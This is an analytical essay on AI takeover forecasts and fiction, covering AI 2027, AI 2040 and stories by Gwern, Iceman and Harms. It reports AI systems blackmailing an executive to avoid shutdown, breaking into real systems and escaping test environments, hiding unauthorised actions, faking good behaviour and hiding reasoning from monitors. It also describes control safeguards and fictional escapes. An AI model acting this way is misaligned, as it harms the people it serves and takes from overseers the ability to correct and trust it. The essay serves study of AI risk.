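All three put at least 80 percent probability on Agent-3 following different goals in different circumstances. Someone who rarely thinks about helping others may still make a large sacrifice to save a drowning child. Similarly, Agent-3 might chase reward in 95 percent of cases and obey the Spec in the 5 percent where it is explicit and unambiguous. Tests with clear right answers would then make Agent-3 look much more obedient than it is.

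In the story, Agent-3 ends up with a heavily distorted version of the Spec, and Agent-4 with by-products such as a drive for knowledge and power. Lifland puts 50 percent on by-products and remembers giving the story's hypothesis 10 or 20 percent. These estimates are consistent because the 50 percent includes cases where by-products exist alongside decent rules, while in the story they crowd out nearly everything else.

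### How goals change during training and across generations

OpenBrain usually makes a new model by training an old one further, so the new model inherits whatever went wrong before. Kokotajlo compares this to a company with a humanitarian mission that the market rewards for profit. The company might drop the mission or reinterpret it. It might hire so many people for ordinary commercial work that the mission seldom comes up, or persuade itself that profit serves the mission best. In most of these cases the managers could sincerely say they still believed in the mission. An AI that had changed in a similar way could describe its goals wrongly without lying, so a lie detector wouldn't reveal the error.

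Kokotajlo expects a model's goals to change much more in the first tenth of this training than in the rest. Later, the model may understand the process well enough to protect its goals by behaving as its trainers want. Further training would then make it more capable without improving its goals, so it matters a great deal how far they have drifted by then.

Whether drift builds up over several generations depends on how much of it people correct. As an invented example, suppose each new model adds one unit of drift and its overseers then remove half of all the drift present. The total is 0.5 units after one generation and 0.75 after two, and it never reaches 1. If the overseers remove none, the total is 10 units after ten generations. This is why it matters so much that Agent-4 designs Agent-5, since Agent-4 then does the correcting instead of people.

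### From odd drives to killing everyone

An AI with strange drives might take over without killing anyone. The race ending follows only if the AI also has almost no concern for humans, or can override that concern, and gains something by removing them.

One reader of *AI 2027* asked when Agent-4 loses its concern for people. The reader argued that present AI systems have many more drives than Agent-4, closely mixed with human ethics, and that their training text is full of arguments against killing. The reader added that an AI could reject OpenBrain's Spec without rejecting all human values. The reader also found the ending odd, because the AI breeds human-like creatures to approve of its work, which suggests that at least one of its drives concerns something like people. Keeping the humans and taking away their power would have been simpler, on this view. And since Agent-5 is supposed to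 be loyal to Agent-4, it shouldn't do something that Agent-4 would regret on reflection.

The authors replied that they were very uncertain and had depicted a fairly grim outcome. They suggested how an AI with some concern for people might still kill them. An AI that simply added up everyone's welfare might accept killing all humans to settle more galaxies sooner. One with a rule against killing might decide that unintended deaths didn't count. But they also thought it quite plausible that Agent-4 would care enough to keep almost everyone alive, perhaps in decent though strange and powerless lives. The story would then be much the same until near the end.

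The reply doesn't explain why training would remove nearly all concern for people. Kokotajlo himself forecasts a 70 percent chance that distorted versions of human rules or intentions would feature prominently in Agent-3's goals. Agent-4 has more training, but its complete indifference to people is still a pessimistic guess.

Even slight concern for humans might be enough for the AI to spare them once it had expanded into space. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would lose very little by leaving Earth's share to people. In mid-2030, however, nearly all of the AI's factories are still on Earth, and working around eight billion people would slow it down. Human survival may therefore depend on how much the AI minds the delay.

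Kokotajlo expects people to lose control to misaligned AI systems unless the companies slow down substantially, but he doesn't treat extinction as the most likely result. In his November 2026 conversation with Erdil, which Patel hosted, he denied thinking that everyone would probably be dead within a couple of years. His prediction requires AI systems to want power or act as if they did, but not to want people dead.

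### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic published a study that placed models from several companies in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, an AI assistant reads a company's email and learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. One reasoned that its main goal was to serve American interests and that it couldn't do so after being shut down. The theory of instrumentally convergent goals predicts this reasoning, although the researchers had written the situation to make blackmail tempting.

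In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic investigated the cause. They concluded that the behaviour came mainly from a gap in the company's safety training, rather than from training that had accidentally rewarded it. The safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so when Claude had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from internet text about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a different name.

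The researchers then tried several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4, which had misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of trials across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced this rate only to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these to about 1 percent. Conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice worked best, achieving the same improvement with 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 85 million. In separate experiments, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

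The advice also improved behaviour in a broader audit, while training on scenarios like the tests did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. It had apparently learned to behave well only in situations like those it was trained on. OpenBrain's quick fixes in the race ending also leave the cause of the misbehaviour in place, but Agent-4 deliberately becomes more careful.

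These findings fit better with the hypothesis that AI systems absorb roles from their training text than with the hypothesis that they seek reward. They also give some reason to doubt *AI 2027*'s explanation, in which reinforcement learning, or training by reward, is the main cause of misalignment. When Kutasov and colleagues added reinforcement learning, their models' behaviour continued to improve. But that training used exercises meant to make the models harmless. The experiment didn't test the effect of rewarding success at long, difficult tasks, which is what causes OpenBrain's problems.

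The improvements also had limits. The models described their own beliefs differently from Claude's, which suggested that they hadn't fully adopted Claude's character. Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) still reported that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update opens with problems in real systems, so the difficulty isn't limited to fictional companies.

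### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems four times during security tests. The company searched about 141,000 records and reported three incidents in July, then found a fourth in records the search had missed. It next searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

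Most of the 481 million records offered no opportunity for a break-in, so the four cases don't give a rate of misbehaviour. The search could also miss misconduct that left no sign of internet access, and it relied on Claude to judge other Claude models.

The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet, so the incidents are poor evidence that Claude wanted to harm anyone. It is harder to excuse a separate case in this way, because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. In all these tests, the models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking.

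Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Kokotajlo's supplement describes something similar to motivated reasoning, in which a model acquires convenient beliefs because they let it get on with its work. Neither fault requires a long-term plan or a desire for power.

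According to Lindsey, Claude and other AI systems have also tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. *AI 2027* predicted similar behavior. In its story, Agent-1 often flatters researchers, and in a few staged demonstrations it hides evidence that it failed at a task. By late 2026, the evidence that AI systems sometimes hide what they have done was stronger than the evidence that they want lasting power. A model can hide a mistake just to get a good score on its current task.

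### Why good behaviour now may not last

Present models behave well most of the time. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, calls them "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection over what an average person would want after the same reflection. Hubinger is still very worried, because people can check what present models do by reading it directly but won't be able to do this reliably with models much smarter than people.

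In early 2024 Hubinger estimated the chances that three kinds of training would lead to catastrophic misalignment. The figures were 5 to 10 percent for learning to predict text, 10 to 15 percent for reinforcement learning that accidentally brings out a misaligned character, and 20 to 25 percent for extensive training on long tasks in the real world. Hubinger has since lowered the first to between 1 and 5 percent. If the other two still hold and the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is between

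1 − 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 29 percent

and

1 − 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.75 ≈ 39 percent.

The largest risk comes from training AIs on long tasks, such as running a business for months, which companies had hardly begun to do when Hubinger wrote. An AI does better at such tasks if it gathers resources, gains influence and avoids being shut down. With enough of this training, it might come to plan consistently for long-term goals of its own and fake good behaviour to protect them. This is close to the account of Agent-4, though Hubinger puts the probability of this outcome well below 50%.

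Hubinger also thinks the misaligned characters seen so far are easy cases. Blackmail over an affair looks like something from fiction, and the models often wrote down their bad reasoning. A more capable model could instead behave as it thought a real superintelligence would. One commenter doubted this because the training text contains no real superintelligence but is full of human ideas of goodness. The commenter also expected each well-behaved model to help supervise a slightly smarter successor, so that developers could learn from many mistakes. Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope, but answered that a misaligned model too weak to take over the world could still sabotage safety research and make its successor loyal to itself. Hubinger added that Anthropic still relied heavily on people to catch problems.

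Patel reports that Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how much we can infer about future AI systems from the niceness of present ones. In many takeover stories, the AI behaves well until it can win, so defenders of these stories can say they expected good behaviour in 2026. But if good behaviour is equally likely whether or not the stories are right, then so is bad behaviour, and the blackmail and break-ins are not evidence for the stories.

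Unless AI systems change as suddenly as Sable does, some that want power would probably try to gain it while they still misjudge their chances. So if researchers kept looking for such attempts as models became more capable, and found only narrow misconduct, they would have a reason to think a secret bid for power less likely.

Such a search depends partly on being able to follow how the models think, which is becoming harder. In December 2026 Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

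## Racing with China and the decisions that change the ending

If researchers caught a model hiding its aims, somebody would have to decide whether to stop using it. In *AI 2027*, the people who decide are more afraid of China than of the model. Similar fears shape many other takeover stories, but they are seldom the reason the AI is dangerous.

### What rivalry changes in the plots

When the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* considers shelving Agent-4, DeepCent is only two months behind, so a longer pause seems likely to lose the race. The fear of losing is also used to justify leaving most of the research to a system that nobody has managed to test properly. In the race ending, it leads both countries to give AI control of more of their military forces.

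If DeepCent didn't exist, OpenBrain could shelve Agent-4 for a year, though it would lose some revenue and its lead over other American companies. The story could still end badly, because Agent-4 would be just as misaligned and the evidence just as inconclusive, but the people who want to keep using it would lose their best argument.

Without rivalry between countries, the story of Sable would hardly change. Galvanic has no close competitor for most of the plot, and it releases Sable because the results look good. A treaty between governments wouldn't stop Critch's production web either, since competition between companies drives that story. In Christiano's 2021 story, the pursuit of profit produces the factories and the false good news, but a suspicious country could close its factories if doing so no longer meant giving up its military power. Rivalry between countries therefore mainly leaves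 people less time, and more time helps only if they can use it to find out what is wrong.

### Whether China is in the same race

Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology to improve many industries and services, and are not aiming for AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of a race partly to American AI companies. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

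This story may be true even though the companies have a stake in it, and a country that wants AI used everywhere may end up with very powerful AI anyway. But if Chan is right, the President in *AI 2027* could refuse to slow down for fear of losing a race to superintelligence that China's leaders hadn't entered. Chan's view also makes a treaty harder to imagine in one respect, because a government that doesn't expect superintelligence has little reason to let American inspectors into its data centres.

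### The deal in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026 as a proposal for getting out of the race. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that would probably not listen. In the story, the American government makes only good decisions. According to Astral Codex Ten, other countries behave as the forecasters think they really would, and cheat when they have a reason to.

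AI is the main issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the next president offers China joint regulation. China accepts because it shares many of America's fears and would gain from an enforced tie, since it is losing the race.

Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow each new chip to a licensed customer. They find most existing chips in data centres too large to hide and trace the rest through sales records. Both countries then move their chips to licensed sites, where the other side's auditors check what the chips are doing. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to get ready. In a July podcast that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo estimated that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that each new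 data centre would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent more.

Companies also have to publish everything about how they train their models except the weights. This lets rivals catch up, which spreads power more widely, and lets outsiders check the safety work. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* sums up the benefit as learning what is scary and then not doing it.

The deal might collapse after several years, when the world could have ten or a hundred times as much computing power, and the race would then restart faster than before. The plan therefore lets each country destroy the other's new data centres, knowing that it would lose its own in return. The scenario calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

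Both countries let AI improve up to a limit that they raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at the level of the best human experts and set billions of AI copies to work on alignment and other problems. The safeguards at this stage work even if the copies aren't trustworthy. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades, guards search visitors for storage drives, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything the copies do. Nobody builds a superintelligence yet because these safeguards couldn't contain it.

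Around 2040, when people are confident that the AI systems are aligned, they give the systems the final say over decisions such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. Human governments continue to make policy. Superintelligence follows soon after. Because people choose this handover, it isn't a takeover, but it would lead to one if they had misjudged the systems.

Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting much longer. Arms agreements tend to break down. The last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and the 2015 deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Inspectors would also miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips, and the forecasters estimate that a secret project using them could set off an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than ten years. Eventually, better chips and algorithms might let a university train a dangerous model. The 2040 date therefore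 depends largely on how long the deal can hold. Nobody knows how long alignment will take, but Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade. The plan allows the pause to continue past 2040 if they haven't finished.

Even this slowdown would be bewildering to live through. The economy grows by about 85 percent a year in the early 2030s, and by 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. The rest live comfortably on a government dividend.

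The scenario describes four other plans. In Plan B, America sabotages its rivals to gain time. In Plan C, it uses its lead to work on safety, roughly as in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending. Plan D is the race, and Plan S shuts down the development of more advanced AI everywhere. The forecasters sympathise with Plan S but think it would be unstable and hard to win support for. Nate Soares prefers Plan S. In a comment that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares predicts that people and AI systems working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks Plan A's best chance is to turn up evidence alarming enough to make leaders switch to Plan S.

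The forecasters give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it does happen. Combining these estimates gives a 4 to 17 percent chance (0.05 × 0.85 to 0.2 × 0.85) that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

### Objections to the deal

Many critics doubted that China would sign. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China leads America in batteries, electricity, robots and much else, and trails by perhaps eight months in AI models. China's leaders may not believe that a gap of a few months would ruin them. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* adds that two countries can fear the same disaster and still disagree about who should keep the lead and who may inspect military sites. One of the scenario's authors conceded that the argument would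 be much weaker if China caught up, but expected America to want a deal more in that case. Even then, whichever country was ahead would also have to want one. As a precedent, Kokotajlo cites the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together constantly although the Soviets were spying on the atomic bomb project. Unlike the danger from AI, however, their common enemy was one whose existence nobody disputed.

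*Is it Actually a Deal?* also argues that the scenario's deal lacks a procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario's 2031, a Chinese company discovers a promising way for AI to learn on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't. The President and Xi Jinping bargain, make threats and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. The critique argues that international agreements exist to keep disputes from being settled by force, and that no government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without such rules. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show that missiles are in the air, whereas experts would argue about whether a dangerous AI project had begun.

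The AI Futures Project member who answered said the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better scheme. He argued that even a loose arrangement would be better than the current situation. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the two governments would sign it.

The same critic objected to the plan's surveillance, because by the 2030s nearly all important work passes through AI and governments could read much of it. The plan caps consumers' guaranteed-private computing power at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the cap on computing without that guarantee is a million times higher. The scenario's author answered that the plan would still work with much more private computing, and that surveillance would probably be worse under every alternative except Plan S.

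Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, called Plan A a form of central planning that would give states the tools for repression. He thinks societies should muddle through by trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that companies would still solve alignment in their own ways, and regulators would ban only the most dangerous research. It adds that the American government can already look inside data centres and take over companies, so inspections would mainly let everyone else see what that government can see. Its best answer is that Plan A allows ten years of trial and error, compared with a few months in a race.

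The alignment researcher Richard Ngo, who had helped improve the plan, found it hard to tell which events were goals and which were forecasts. The authors wrote a supplement to separate them, but admit that the problem is inherent in the format. Ngo also disputed the emphasis on a race with China. Mowshowitz thought that officials in Washington already think in terms of such a race and would dismiss a plan that didn't.

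Vitalik Buterin attributed most of the quarrel to differing views on whether superintelligence is near. He would lean towards the plan if he were sure superintelligence would arrive in 2030, but he isn't. He suggested that both sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent, that would make them more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would keep to such an agreement, because developers have ignored earlier red lines.

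### The same decisions in 2026

In the stories, a few people face a clear choice at a dramatic moment. OpenAI came close to such a moment in July 2026, when it revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies to score higher on a security test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes another pause, which began on 20 September and lasted 11 days, after a research model gained limited internet access. Both pauses followed a clear breach. The committee in *AI 2027* has only ambiguous signs of misalignment and could lose the lead if it shelves Agent-4, so OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence of how a company would act on suspicion alone.

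Telling the public is also easier after a breach. OpenAI disclosed the July break-ins itself, but the companies it had hacked could have disclosed them instead. When a company only suspects its AI, as with Agent-4, there are no outside victims to speak up, so in both *AI 2027* and Veld's version the public needs a whistleblower to find out. Otherwise, only a few insiders would know there was a decision to make. With Plan A's research transparency, those insiders would no longer control most of that decision.

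A president could legally merge the AI companies without any evidence of misalignment. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that taking over the companies would be the simplest promise a candidate could make in an election about AI. The benefit of a merger is much less clear. It might protect a lead over China, as in the slowdown ending, but it would also remove the independent competitor that Davidson considers so valuable.

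The treaty is the least realistic of these choices as the story presents it. In *AI 2027*, China offers a pause in November 2027, and the President can accept or refuse. If nobody had built the monitoring technology by then, neither country could check the other's compliance for a year or more. Governments therefore have to make the important decision, whether to fund that technology, earlier and with less evidence of danger.

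The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, was largely about this earlier decision. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counts 1,224 signatories from leading AI companies and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted to be able to slow down if necessary and weren't asking for an immediate halt.

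A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested starting with American rules and seeking a treaty afterwards, the reverse of the order in *AI 2040*. It argued that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and steal American methods. The government might begin with a temporary pause. It might then make companies use, for example, 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for published safety research, or let them use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Under the nine-month rule, OpenBrain would still have been using something like Agent-1 to build Agent-4.

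The group's preferred rule would limit the risk each company may take, perhaps to a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month. If three companies each took that risk for 18 months, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42 percent.

The group concedes that even 1 percent per month is an enormously high limit. It based the figure on an illustration in which a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 percent risk of AI takeover, and it is highly uncertain about the real numbers.

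In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the head of the company winning the race shouldn't decide how fast the race goes. Saunders (2026) recounts in *AIPolitics 29* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told the companies to go ahead and slow down by themselves. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also sided with Trump, who had called the alarm about AI a hoax. Trump rejected a slowdown, citing competition from China.

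Sacks overlooks how closely matched the leading American companies are. A company that waited 90 days alone could fall behind the others. In November Amodei proposed making them all wait. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) lists the main points: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a delay of 60 to 90 days before a new model is used to help build the next. Under such a rule, Agent-4 in *AI 2027* could not have been used for AI research until around the end of 2027. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already observes a 14-day version.

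Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Costly audits could have that effect, since large companies can afford them more easily. The delay is harder to explain this way, because it would hold back whichever company had the strongest model. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. But a day later, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had joined Anthropic in asking for strict limits.

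China remained the main obstacle. Reuters reported in early November that Trump didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave America far behind China, and later that month Bloomberg quoted him opposing "any form of robust regulation". If America's lead is eight months and Chinese companies keep their present pace, America could take two 90-day delays without losing its lead, but not three. It could take more if Chinese companies depend on American models as heavily as the AI Futures Project believes. Officials could investigate that dependence now, before they have to decide about a system like Agent-4.

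## Takeover written as fiction

Several people who worry about AI have written takeover as fiction. Many of them belong to the rationalist community, a loose group interested in clear reasoning and the future of AI, many of whose members gather on the website LessWrong. Unlike forecasters, they don't have to think their plots are likely. They mostly use a plot to work out what one idea about AI would mean in practice. In Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), an AI escapes on the first day of its training and people lose control of the internet within about a week, so a 90-day wait before companies use a new model for research would make no difference.

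### An AI that takes on a role

Gwern wanted to show how an AI could become superhuman within days using only effects researchers had already seen in neural networks. An annotated version links steps in the plot to machine learning papers.

A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts a training run to satisfy a reviewer, then goes out to the bars. The program, HQU, tests many networks and keeps those that earn the most reward across a huge range of tasks. The run uses less than 50,000 petaflop-days of computing, the level at which companies must report a run. Regulators chose that limit because an earlier rogue AI had needed more than 75,000, but better methods have made it outdated. At three in the morning, HQU suddenly improves. It works out that it is an agent in training and that its reward is just software on another computer.

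HQU then reads an old web page about Clippy, an AI that behaves well until it can seize power and make paperclips. HQU is very good at playing characters because it has learned to predict text, and Clippy's history looks like its own. It puts the chance that it is Clippy at 1 in 100,000. It also imagines how much reward Clippy would get by seizing the computers that set the reward. If that reward is more than 100,000 times what HQU would give up, acting like Clippy is worthwhile.

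Its first Clippy-like actions then count as further evidence that it is Clippy. The probability rises to 0.1 percent, and the log odds go up by one every hour. If Gwern means natural logarithms, the odds multiply by about 2.7 each hour, and the probability would reach 50 percent after another seven hours.

A language model uses the text it has already produced to infer which character is speaking, so the loop isn't absurd, even though a person who knew why they had done something wouldn't learn much from having done it. Anthropic's later finding that Claude's blackmail came partly from dramatic stories about AI supports Gwern's idea that a model can learn a villain's role from what it reads, but it doesn't show that a model could adopt the role overnight from its own output and keep it.

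HQU escapes through a badly written website and doesn't know whether anyone has noticed. Hiding for years, as Sable does, would be best if nobody has but fatal if somebody has, so it hurries. It exploits a flaw in a cryptocurrency to get several hundred million dollars, rents computers at $50 million an hour, and breaks into about a billion devices. Within a week it has used about 1,000 times as much computing power as the largest training run people had done. Gwern assumes that such runs double in size every 18 months, so people would have needed ten doublings, or about 15 years, to reach that scale.

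A government laboratory has a far larger AI, LevAIthan, which it has taken great care to keep safe. LevAIthan consists of many weaker models that have to communicate in language people can read. People or older models randomly replace some of them, which makes secret codes useless. LevAIthan detects the attack and tells the managers to push the big red button. They don't have the authority to do that, so they start a second run to rule out a false alarm, and drones attack the laboratory before the run finishes. This is a good objection to Buterin's proposal to rely on defensive AI. People may still lose with a trustworthy system because the checks needed to make it trustworthy slow it down.

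The references make the story look better supported than it is. A paper can show that one effect is real, but the plot needs many such effects to occur together in a single small run. The ending also depends on swarms of tiny machines that kill people, and Gwern spends only a paragraph on them.

### Machines that follow their instructions

A writer called Iceman published *Friendship is Optimal* online in 2012. The storytelling wiki TV Tropes describes the plot in detail. Hanna, an AI expert who runs a game studio, builds an AI called CelestAI to run an online game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. CelestAI's only aim is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". An earlier AI of Hanna's had shown signs of wanting to take over the world, so she forbids CelestAI to coerce anyone. It also needs people's consent before it moves their minds permanently into the game, a process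 that destroys their bodies.

CelestAI obeys these rules to the letter. It persuades a lonely man named David by talking about his failures at dating, and it gets another man, Lars, drunk before asking for his agreement. Under its definition, consent only requires saying the right words, even if the person is drunk or doesn't understand them. As more people leave, essential jobs go undone and life outside gets worse, which makes the offer harder for everyone else to refuse. The last man left refuses until he dies, and CelestAI then turns the Earth into computing hardware and spreads through space. It takes in one alien species that happens to fit its definition of "human" and uses others as raw material.

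The plot concerns whether an AI that does exactly what its maker asked would be safe. CelestAI has no hidden aim like Agent-4's, and most people inside the game are happy. As in Laine's story, it is debatable whether this is a takeover, because nearly everyone consents. But CelestAI arranges the circumstances in which they consent, and nobody can reverse the result.

In a review of the cartoon, Gwern reports that readers split evenly over whether the story describes a utopia or a horrifying dystopia. A typical reader thought it would be hell but still better than the present world. *Varieties of Doom* calls the story quasi-utopian because everyone gets a social circle designed for them, so nobody has to feel inferior and alone beside a superintelligence. The disagreement among readers may be the most useful thing about the story. Most people would approve of an AI that "satisfies human values"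 if they heard only the phrase, but Iceman's readers disagree when they have to decide whether they mind the manipulation, the loss of their bodies or the dead aliens.

In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, which went online in 2002, a computer bound by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics learns to control matter. The First Law forbids it to let humans come to harm, so it abolishes death. People can have almost anything they want except real danger, and the main character, Caroline, passes the time by staging her own gruesome deaths. Williams suggests that an all-powerful machine with a rule against harm would leave people very little say over their own lives.

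### Max Harms's novels

Max Harms, the alignment researcher who defended the story of Sable, published the three Crystal novels between 2016 and 2018. Their narrator, Face, is one of several minds that share a robot's body. Each has a single purpose, and they bargain over what the robot does. Face wants people to know and admire it, so it studies them closely and is often charming, but it doesn't care about their welfare for its own sake. The novels show concretely what it might be like for one AI to have several competing goals, as Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect of Agent-3.

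Harms's *Red Heart* (2025) is a spy thriller about Chen Bai, an American agent who works on alignment at a secret Chinese project that has built an AI called Yunna. Harms wanted to show corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people understand and correct it. Yunna's central aim is to be open to one person, her principal. When Bai says something embarrassing and asks her not to repeat it, she replies that she will report both the remark and the request. The scene shows that such an AI could never keep a friend's secret from its principal, which a reader might not notice from a technical definition.

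In the review *Red Heart* (2025), Bayesian Investor wanted Harms to say more about whom such an AI should obey. Harms hints that humanity may have to give up on letting many people influence the leading AI, but doesn't justify this at length. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* has the same problem, since a small committee controls an obedient superintelligence.

The novel can't show that anyone knows how to build Yunna. Another review, *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It*, objects that giving an AI this particular value looks as hard as giving it any other. By October 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him, Harms had set out the theory, but essentially nobody had tested it in experiments.

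The same reviewer found *Red Heart* more believable than *AI 2027*, partly because Yunna seemed difficult but in theory possible for the hero to beat. A commenter replied that a real superintelligence would be beatable only in the sense that the commenter could in theory beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and the reviewer said he probably agreed. If so, the novel is easier to believe partly because its AI is weaker than the kind people worry about.

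### What a plot requires

Most novels need a main character whose choices matter. Bayesian Investor noticed that Bai is an ordinary young man for much of *Red Heart* and at other times a mild version of James Bond. Gwern avoids this problem by having the AI drive the plot, while the MoogleBook researcher just sleeps, goes to work and argues online, mostly in bracketed passages. This is probably more realistic about how little most individuals could affect a fast takeover, but it would be hard to sustain for 300 pages.

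Readers also need to understand what the AI wants. *A Review of Red Heart, the New Alignment Novel by Max Harms*, written by a friend of Harms, finds Yunna believable largely because she is so human. A real system might instead have a mixture of habits that nobody could put into words. Gwern gives HQU thoughts that readers can follow, then mocks the idea that it matters whether the AI really thinks, solemnly explaining that it only fake-thinks and fake-plans but that the deaths are real.

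Suspense requires a contest that either side might win. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the killer robot in *Terminator 2* should have succeeded as soon as it had a clear line of sight to its target, and that its makers could have sent a nuclear bomb instead. In *The Real Fanfic Is the Friends We Made Along the Way*, a writer of rationalist fiction admits to giving up some of a story's power to teach in order to entertain.

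Slow, uneven progress is also hard to dramatise. Willison (2023) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who observed that novelists had written about superintelligence for decades but that none, as far as he knew, had foreseen that millions of people would first talk to slightly intelligent machines at almost no cost. Bayesian Investor couldn't tell how fast Yunna was improving, because her trainers are hardly ever surprised by what she can do, but conceded that realistic signs might be too subtle for a novel. Richard Ngo's *The Gentle Romance* follows one man from his first AI assistant to a wholly virtual life, but it is about love rather than takeover.

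Fictional endings also distort the odds, but not always in the same direction. Bostrom has remarked that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, even though this may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots. But *Forecasting Through Fiction* suggests that a story about people who think they can handle a dangerous AI would end in disaster, because pride usually comes before a fall in fiction and success would be dull. A reader therefore can't correct for the effect by assuming that fiction is always too optimistic or always too pessimistic.

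### Fictional evidence and the case for fiction

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that even careful correction wouldn't be enough, because a novelist has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster can spread probability over many. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black disc with 45 percent.

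Yudkowsky also objects to starting a discussion by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix*. He treats that plot as a 100-bit proposition, one of about 2¹⁰⁰ equally specific possibilities. It would take 98 bits of evidence to narrow these down to four, and only then would it make sense to ask whether this one is true. The film makes people consider this possibility without supplying any of that evidence. They don't believe the film, but they treat its events as if they had once happened somewhere else. Yudkowsky once caught himself defending a character in a Vernor Vinge novel by arguing that the character had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character was fictional.

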